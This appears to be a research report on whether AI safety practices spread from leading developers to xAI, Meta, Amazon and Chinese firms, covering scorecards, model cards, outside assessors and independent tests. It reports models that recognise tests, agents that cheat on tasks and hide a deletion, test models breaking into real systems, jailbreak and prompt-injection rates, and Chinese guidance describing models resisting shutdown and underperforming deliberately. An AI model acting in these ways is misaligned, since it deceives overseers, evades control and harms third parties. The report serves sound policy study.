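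xAI's problems were more basic. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. Reviewers also criticised its weak elicitation and its failure to say who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They condemned reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of children on a large scale, but xAI already had an F for current harms, so that explains little of its fall.

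Part of the change in both companies' scores may come from whether they answered the institute's survey. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, while Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025. Answering earns credit under one of the indicators and gives reviewers information that a company may not publish elsewhere, such as its whistleblower policy. xAI's scores fell most clearly in governance and information sharing, the two areas where not answering is likely to lower a score the most. Meta's new framework was a real change, but the difference in survey participation makes it harder to tell how much either company's conduct changed.

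### Good work that earns no points

Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce none of the three points for red-teaming, although it reported 19 internal and two external exercises, because it didn't give enough detail about what they covered or how it organised them. Google got no credit for the cybersecurity of its model weights because the scorers found nothing about it in connection with Gemini, its flagship model. Google may well protect those weights better than a smaller company that describes its precautions at length.

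A developer that works carefully but publishes little will therefore score like one that does very little. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice in its own index. The index leaves out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

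Scorecards can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

These errors probably make the Forum members' lead look larger than it is, since big companies have more people to write reports and answer questionnaires. Wan and colleagues found in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that developers who prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

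The choice of graders also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a political position more than safety practice. Reviewers also choose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

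The institute's views could make all the grades harsher without changing how the companies rank. They would distort the comparison only if reviewers were more lenient with companies that share their worries. That is possible, because the index counts whether a company's leaders speak publicly about extreme risks.

Mistral, which entered the index in 2026 and came last with 0.33, has a different objection. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about some indicators, since a developer has little control over a model that others run and modify. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Testing before release matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it once it's released.

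Agreement between scorecards is weaker confirmation than it seems because the scorecards are not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI. Klyman and Bommasani, two of the researchers behind the White House study, also worked on the transparency index, which was a model for the study's method.

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker, launched in December 2026, that found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst. The tracker can show that a model behaves badly, but not whether its developer knew that before releasing it.

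## What second-tier developers did when they released models

Meta, xAI and Amazon have all reported tests for severe dangers in models they have released. Meta has gone furthest. In July 2026 it reported that a new model might have reached its high-risk threshold, and released the model after adding safeguards it judged sufficient. xAI launched its flagship model in July 2025 without a safety report. It has published reports regularly since, but its tests look less demanding. Amazon has evaluated two generations of models under its framework.

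Developers that published fuller safety documents have not reliably released better-behaved models. In tests published in December 2026, an xAI model cheated in about half of its runs, and a model from Google, a leading developer, cheated more often.

### Six releases by three companies

| Model | Safety document | Severe dangers covered | Testing | Link to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4 | Card six weeks after the July 2025 release | Misuse, risky tendencies, dual-use skills | Included a refusal test with single messages | Framework still a draft at release |
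| xAI Grok 4.20 | Card dated April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation | Mostly one agent at a time | Capability tests followed xAI's framework |
| Meta Muse Spark | Report dated 20 days after the April 2026 launch | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; loss of control | Meta's own tests and outside tests by Apollo Research | Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable |
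| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | Report dated July 2026 | Same as Muse Spark | Some hacking tests with reduced guardrails | High risk not ruled out for weapons and hacking; release after safeguards |
| Meta Muse Wonder | Card at the October 2026 launch, fuller report promised | Same as Muse Spark | Included a test of refusals to help with hacking | High risk not ruled out for weapons; moderate or lower after safeguards |
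| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Evaluation published the month after the December 2025 release | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; automated AI research | Amazon's usual methods are benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies | Evaluation under Amazon's framework |

Every model in the table reached customers, so the table can't show how often a bad test result stops a release. It does show that outsiders often had to wait for details. Grok 4's card appeared six weeks after the model became available, and Nova 2 Lite's evaluation appeared at least four weeks after. The companies may well have finished testing before release, but outsiders can't raise objections before a release if the report comes out after it.

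### xAI after Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, although the Seoul signatories had promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but had given no details. Other large developers had drawn criticism for publishing their reports late, whereas xAI seemed to have skipped its report entirely.

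xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated 20 August 2025, sorts its tests into three groups: willingness to help with abuse, concerning tendencies in the model itself, and dual-use capabilities, which could help a weapon-maker as well as an honest scientist. It matches tests to dangers sensibly. For example, a terrorist group making chemical weapons would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, while an AI trying to steal its own weights would need to be good at hacking and manipulating people.

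Either xAI had these results in July and could have published at least a summary at launch, or it didn't have them and they can't have informed the decision to release. Its framework was still a draft with only example limits, so Grok 4 had no settled threshold to pass.

In one case, a second-tier developer tested another's model and published an unflattering result. Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models through its Azure cloud service, warns customers on its *Grok 4* page that its own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than others it offered in the same way. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety tests and jailbreak tests, which check whether users can talk a model out of its restrictions. Microsoft offered the model despite these results.

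After August 2025, xAI published model cards much more regularly. The next one, for a coding model, is dated six days after Grok 4's. Cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 followed by November, and xAI has since published cards for Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI now promises a detailed card for each frontier model, including safety evaluations. Public criticism is a plausible reason for the change. Nolan judged xAI against what had become an industry standard, so the leading developers' practice may have spread to xAI through press coverage, without anyone there setting out to imitate them.

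The quality of the testing is harder to judge, but some of it was undemanding. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reuses the refusal test from earlier cards, in which the model receives a single harmful request and a second model grades whether it helped. This doesn't test how the model responds to attackers who keep trying. Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products, attacked models over several messages. It succeeded 88% of the time against one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, a related model, which was the worst result in its tests.

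xAI did not rely only on the model to refuse. It also put filters in front of Grok 4.1 to block requests about biological and chemical weapons, and used Grok itself to generate attacks for training them. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concludes that the overall risk is low because the safeguards curtail "a majority of the risk". That is hard to check, since a majority could mean 51% or 99%.

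xAI has also changed which version of a model it tests. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports dual-use tests on a version from shortly before release. Anthropic, by comparison, ran its final rounds of tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The difference may be small, but late training can change how a model behaves. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports results on the version that customers use, unless it notes otherwise.

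Grok 4.20 can run as one agent or as several working together, which raises a newer problem for testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation under the company's framework, but xAI ran its tests in single-agent mode unless it stated otherwise. Agents can sometimes do more together than alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together, the agents reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. The incident involved about 1,200 agents, so it is only a rough guide to Grok, but it is a good reason to test the multi-agent mode fully.

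The emphasis of xAI's cards then shifted. The Grok 4.20 card introduces itself as an assessment of the model's safety, but the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says its primary purpose is to describe what the model can do and where it is most useful. It adds that xAI does not restrict any legitimate use. A card with that purpose can still contain safety results, but anyone who measures adoption by counting cards would treat the two alike, even if the second is closer to a product guide.

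### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta also started poorly. It had a safety framework but released no technical report for Llama 4. The framework covered only forthcoming models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so Meta could have argued that it did not apply to Llama 4. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether Meta had applied it.

Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new series of models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop an AI system.

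Meta seems to have borrowed some of its names from Anthropic and OpenAI. It calls its new document the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and publishes its test results in a "Safety & Preparedness Report". Anthropic's policy also has "scaling" in its title, and OpenAI's has "preparedness". Meta could have picked both words independently, since "scaling" is a common term in AI, but it didn't have to use either.

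Meta's full *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, presents the evidence behind the launch decision. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its assistant, Meta AI. It also had Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, test the model. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested at a higher rate than any model Apollo had examined before.

That finding weakens some of Meta's other results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Tests of knowledge are less affected, unless the model deliberately underperforms. Meta deserves credit for publishing the finding, since it gave readers a reason to doubt the company's own conclusions.

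Meta then released a version of Muse Spark in which several agents work on a problem together. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a targeted selection of Meta's tests and concludes that the model remains in the same risk categories as Muse Spark. A smaller set of tests is reasonable when the underlying model is the same. Meta examined the use of multiple agents, the change most likely to add new abilities, whereas xAI had tested Grok 4.20 mostly as a single agent.

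The clearest link between a test and a release came in July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons and for hacking. Meta then added several layers of safeguards and tested them. It concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" in every area and wrote, "we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1". The old framework had a similar rule, but Meta now reported that a model might have triggered it.

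Meta reports that a test result led it to add safeguards, which is good evidence of substantive adoption. It is weaker evidence that Meta would withhold a model, because Meta set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. If it reaches the same conclusion about every model that triggers the threshold, the framework will make Meta's releases safer but will never prevent one.

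Muse Spark 1.1 also caused a serious accident. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that the model had got onto the internet during hacking tests and broken into a real organisation's systems. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company contained its models, how it watched for unusual activity and who had approved weaker guardrails for the tests.

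Weaker guardrails are normal in thorough testing, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. So the accident suggests that Meta was trying to find the model's full abilities, which many second-tier frameworks don't require. It also shows that a more demanding test needs better containment, and Meta's was not good enough. OpenAI's tests had led to the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, so this failure was not limited to second-tier developers.

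Meta had rated the model's loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower in July. An attack on a real company doesn't necessarily contradict that rating, since a model given a hacking task may not detect that its target is real. But Meta should have explained to its readers how the attack fitted with the rating.

Meta launched its next models on 12 October with a model card (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three areas. It promised a full report with further safety evaluations "soon", so customers again had access to the models before Meta published the details.

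Meta also kept more control over these models than it had over Llama. Anyone could download Llama and run it without Meta's filters, while Meta offers Muse Wonder through its own programming interface and coding product. A company can enforce safeguards much better on a model that runs on its own computers. Meta may have made this change for commercial reasons, but the change also made it much easier to keep the promise to reduce risk before release.

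The leading developers' example is only one possible cause of Meta's improvement. Legal deadlines were approaching, and Meta's models were becoming capable enough to reach its thresholds. Meta also said when it launched Muse Wonder that it had begun rebuilding its AI work from the ground up 14 months earlier.

### Amazon's evaluations

Amazon's case is in some ways more useful, because the company has reported results under its safety framework twice. After publishing the framework, it reported how Nova Premier, then its most capable model, performed against the thresholds. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) did the same for a model from the next generation.

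The framework covers three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and AI that automates AI research. It sets a critical threshold for each, and a model that crosses one must have extra safeguards or not be released. Of the three, covering automated AI research is the strongest evidence that the company took safety seriously, because a company that only wanted to look respectable could have left it out, as most second-tier developers did.

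Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* thanks METR, which also advised other developers, for feedback on its drafts. Some of the framework's resemblance to the leaders' policies may therefore have come through METR rather than from direct imitation.

The evaluation came out in January, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives the model's publication date as 2 December 2025. Amazon's framework requires an assessment before every release, so the tests should have been finished by then, but outsiders had to trust that they were. Amazon also produced a combined technical report and model card for the Nova 2 family, which describes built-in safeguards in general terms.

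Krishna and colleagues describe Nova 2.0 Lite as one of the most capable reasoning models in its family of four and the one Amazon had made generally available. Evaluating the model most customers can use makes sense, but if a developer offers a stronger model to a few customers first, outsiders may not see results for the model that most needs testing.

Amazon describes fairly demanding testing methods in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, an account of its practices for an international reporting scheme. It lists automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, and says it will retest models before major updates that could make them much more capable. But it uses these methods "as appropriate", so some models may not go through an uplift study.

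Nova 2 Lite also did well in Cisco's tests, where attacks over several messages succeeded about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, including Anthropic's. This result covers only one kind of attack, and a model can resist attacks partly by refusing too many harmless requests. It is still a useful check because Amazon did not choose the questions.

Amazon, a second-tier developer, built safety evaluation into its ordinary releases without much publicity, but it is unclear from this case whether the evaluations ever changed a release.

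### Outside assessors working inside developers

Practices that the leading developers adopted only recently help show how far behind the second tier is. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Assessors there can examine training, internal data and how staff make decisions, as well as test what the finished model does, which is all they could do with access to the model alone.

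On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

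OpenAI had already tried something similar after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at its offices in July and August, instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back so it could answer questions about how it had selected the data, and again to provide a fuller set after METR pointed out what was missing. METR thought this greatly improved its report. Outsiders with only the public model would probably not have known what to ask for.

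METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report explained otherwise.

OpenAI's announcement came about a month after Anthropic's, but OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, since METR had worked on site at OpenAI that summer. The two companies may have been responding to the same pressure for outside scrutiny, or METR may have proposed similar terms to both.

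It is too early to tell how far the second tier will lag in adopting embedded assessors. Most of the second-tier developers that published a framework had done so about 17 months after Anthropic published its own. At that pace, embedded assessors would reach the second tier in about March 2028. However, developers had a government deadline to speed up their work on frameworks, and there isn't one yet for embedded assessors.

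Under the White House accord, Meta, Nvidia and xAI must hire auditors by the end of 2026. Unlike METR at Anthropic, those auditors may have no right to publish. If Meta or xAI gave an outside group the right to publish findings from inside the company without a government requiring it, that would be much better evidence that safety practices are spreading than another framework would be.

Meta might find an assessor more easily than most developers, because it has already worked with Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. A smaller developer could have trouble finding one at all, since few organisations do these assessments and they may prefer to work with the companies that have the most capable models.

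### How the released models behave

Independent tests add to companies' documents about their safety plans by showing some of what the models actually do. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, late 2025) lists scores on a test of how models handle risky requests. The table compares those scores with Cisco's results and with the newest figures, which come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security. Gray Swan's figures for xAI, Anthropic and Google's weakest model come from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

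| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Other second-tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute: handling risky requests, 0 to 1 (higher is better) | 0.90 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.93 (GPT-5) | 0.74 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.40 (Grok 4) | 0.71 (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Cisco: successful attacks over several messages (lower is better) | 11–16% (Claude models) | 25% (GPT-5.4) | 73% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 88% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 8% (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite) |
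| Gray Swan: runs with cheating (lower is better) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |

xAI's results are consistently poor, which fits its weak framework. But the other results in the table don't closely match the quality of the developers' frameworks. SaferAI gave Amazon's framework 18% and Google DeepMind's 20%, yet Cisco's attacks succeeded about nine times as often against Google's model as against Amazon's. In late 2025, Google's model also scored only slightly higher than Meta's Llama 4.

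Google also did badly in a test of how much it costs to bypass a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood every attack the group ran, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were much weaker.

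Gray Swan's test instead measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

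Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results. The Gemini 4 models came next, at 8.0% to 19.5%, along with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5, at 14.1%. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, the table would look like good evidence for the leading developers' practices, because their models would all do fairly well and xAI's would come last.

Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't fit that account. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as the company's Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. A company-wide framework can't explain such large differences between one company's models. Differences in training are a more likely cause, and developers may also have reduced cheating from one generation to the next.

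Frameworks also mostly address other problems, such as help with weapons, and a model that cheats at routine office tasks may be far below every threshold. The 62.8% shows that a developer can have a detailed framework and still release a model that people shouldn't trust to work unsupervised, but it isn't evidence that Google DeepMind broke its framework.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little. The gaps between those models and the bottom two are far too large to be due to chance.

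Cheating rates also depend on how each organisation defines and detects cheating, which makes them hard to compare. In its hacking tests, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted actions that went outside the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly forbade. It used another AI model to find them and treated the results as lower bounds because that model could miss some.

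The ranking also changes with the task. Some of the models that did worst on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, were ones anyone can download. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed within 15 different attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 new safety tests.

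Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will lead companies to compete on safety as well as ability. That competition could spread good practice faster than frameworks have, because customers can see a bad score without reading a policy. Developers might also train for the test, although Gray Swan keeps its questions private to make that harder. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

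### Private testing and unusual companies

Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). xAI may have tested Grok 4 thoroughly before July 2025 and shown the results to a government. If so, customers would not have benefited, but xAI's conduct would be better than its publications suggest.

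A company might also release a model after overruling its safety staff. The model card wouldn't show this, and often only company insiders know.

Meta, xAI and Amazon are also unusual among second-tier developers because they can afford large teams and attract a lot of press attention. A start-up such as Magic has less money to spend on testing and less reason to fear bad publicity, so the record of these three probably makes the second tier as a whole look more diligent than it is.

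## Chinese developers and their separate sources of safety practice

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no Chinese company is on METR's list of developers with a published safety framework. The ideas in those frameworks have still reached China through an industry pledge, guidance from a national standards committee and a template framework from a Shanghai laboratory. Chinese developers rarely publish tests for severe dangers, so it is hard to tell how much these ideas have changed what they do. The best evidence of a change came in August 2026, when Z.ai delayed releasing a model's weights because of the model's hacking ability.

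China is a useful comparison because no Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and Chinese regulators have their own priorities. If a Chinese developer tests its models much as Anthropic does, it did not learn the practice at Forum meetings.

### The Chinese companies that signed at Seoul

Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax and 01.AI, had published the framework it promised. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai to publish one, and there is no sign that MiniMax or 01.AI has done so since.

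It is unclear why they signed and then published nothing. Their best excuse is that their models may not have been advanced enough for the pledge to cover. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But Naver and Cohere published frameworks even though they could have used the same excuse.

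The excuse had become weaker for Z.ai by August 2026. Its *GLM-5.3* page describes the model as state of the art on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities. Z.ai was also no longer a small start-up. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with a market value of $7 billion, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The three companies may also have cared more about pledges at home. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that leading Chinese institutions launched a China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit, where the Seoul frameworks were due. Five months later, the association convened the session at which Chinese companies updated their domestic safety commitments. Companies could take part in these domestic efforts without writing a framework.

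### What Chinese rules and pledges ask for

Chinese developers must follow one set of rules, and several other documents are voluntary. The table is based mainly on Zhang and colleagues' account.

| Document | Status | What it asks of developers | Weapons and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (August 2023) | Binding | Register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before launch | Not a focus |
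| Basic security requirements (in effect November 2025) | Recommended standard that gives the Measures concrete criteria | Test for 31 kinds of risk, document training data, plan for emergencies | Not a focus, though an early draft mentioned them |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments (December 2024, updated July 2025) | Voluntary | Assess models before release, keep testing them, fix vulnerabilities | The update mentions misuse in "frontier fields" |
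| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025 and 2026) | Non-binding guidance | Match technical and management measures to listed risks | Covered |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Example for developers to adopt | Set thresholds, test against them, add safeguards or restrict the model | Covered, with thresholds |

China's binding rules for AI companies barely cover severe risks, which are addressed in non-binding documents instead. Under the Interim Measures, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. The government can therefore keep a model off the market, a power that nobody had over the Seoul signatories. But a developer could meet the requirements without checking whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

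Regulators considered going further in a February 2024 draft of the security requirements, where they told developers to pay close attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The final standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November. Zhang and colleagues now recommend adding tests for catastrophic risks to the required assessment.

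Other recent rules haven't filled the gap. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but creates no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, and the national guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

#### The industry commitments

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the commitments of the state-backed AI Industry Alliance of China in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to continue red-teaming and "alignment checks" throughout a model's life. Five more companies signed the updated version in July 2025.

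The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted that the alliance presented the pledge as a domestic initiative, although its language and its promises about red-teaming and transparency were similar to those in the Seoul Commitments. The pledge came seven months after Seoul, so its drafters had time to borrow from the commitments. They seem to have left out the most demanding part, since Zhang and colleagues' account mentions neither capability thresholds nor a promise to withhold a model. Late adopters elsewhere left out much the same things.

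#### The national framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, a committee that writes technical standards, and the national computer emergency team. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. The framework isn't binding, but it may preview future standards and regulations, according to a later Carnegie Endowment (2025) article. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator has used yearly updates of the framework to keep its influence without rushing out new binding law.

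The 2025 revision made severe risks more prominent. It added the prevention of loss of control as a principle and warned that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also called for a national system of safety assessment (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The revision introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, which resemble the tiers in Western frameworks. OpenAI's capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas the Chinese grades also depend on where and how widely people use an AI system, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A hospital system with modest abilities could therefore rank above a much more capable model that few people use.

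TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, issued in September 2026, is closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. It calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic AI risks and warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It describes models that refused to shut down, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of test environments into real systems.

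TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and doesn't name the companies. The break-ins closely resemble the accidents that Meta and OpenAI had during testing that summer, so Chinese guidance probably draws on what American developers disclosed. If so, those disclosures influenced policy in a country where hardly any company publishes similar ones.

#### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Chinese document that most resembles a Western safety framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks in hacking, biology and loss of control. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

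One of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To test whether a model crosses this line, the framework recommends two benchmarks written in the United States, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. It also recommends predicting a model's abilities before training, testing it before release and monitoring it afterwards. The framework includes thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and halts, as do Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies.

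Shanghai AI Laboratory has used its framework to assess the risks of current models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report it has updated several times. But this is different from a company testing its own model and then deciding whether to release it. A year after the framework appeared, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had still not published frameworks of their own.

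The framework may have more influence through official standards. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a group whose vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and other state-linked bodies. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. METR helped spread similar ideas in the West by advising companies, but in China standards committees may be a more direct route.

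Some Chinese authors cite Western work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, referred to risk frameworks from the European Union, the United Kingdom and major AI developers in a November 2025 report. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, describe the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and recommend that China require similar ones.

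### What Chinese developers disclosed

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had such results by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

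The 3.6% probably makes these companies look worse than a count of their main models would, because a minor variant counts as much as a flagship model and the period starts two years before Anthropic published the first framework. Without the same count for American developers, we also can't easily tell how unusual the figure is. But a survey by Concordia AI, which works with Chinese developers and has less reason to make them look bad, found that only three of the 13 it examined had published results of risk evaluations.

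Even when these companies publish something, it rarely includes tests for severe dangers. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking, two of the dangers that worry the leading developers most, but it didn't publish the results. That report relied on an unnamed source, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests were or whether DeepSeek would have held back a model that did badly. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, which are useful for safety but don't address weapons.

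The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendency towards misalignment than other Chinese developers did, and with having safety work in both its model team and its company-wide security team. The institute's reviewers still failed Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai on risk assessment.

Of the Chinese developers, Z.ai has disclosed the most to outside graders. It was the only one to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and reviewers noted some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for managing risks from models used inside the company. A year earlier, Z.ai told the institute that the released version of its latest flagship model was the same one that had gone through final safety evaluations (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That is good practice, but Z.ai had not published a framework, so readers couldn't tell what those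 evaluations had to cover.

Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, is harder to judge. Concordia AI reported in late October 2026 that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for offensive hacking, three months after the British and American governments published a test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The foreign test may have prompted the change, but pressure from Chinese regulators or Moonshot's own results could also have done so.

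### Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting flaws. Both models had the same base, so all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai wrote that the hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

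Z.ai published GLM-5.3's benchmark scores, then spent two weeks evaluating the model with vetted security partners before releasing the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking.

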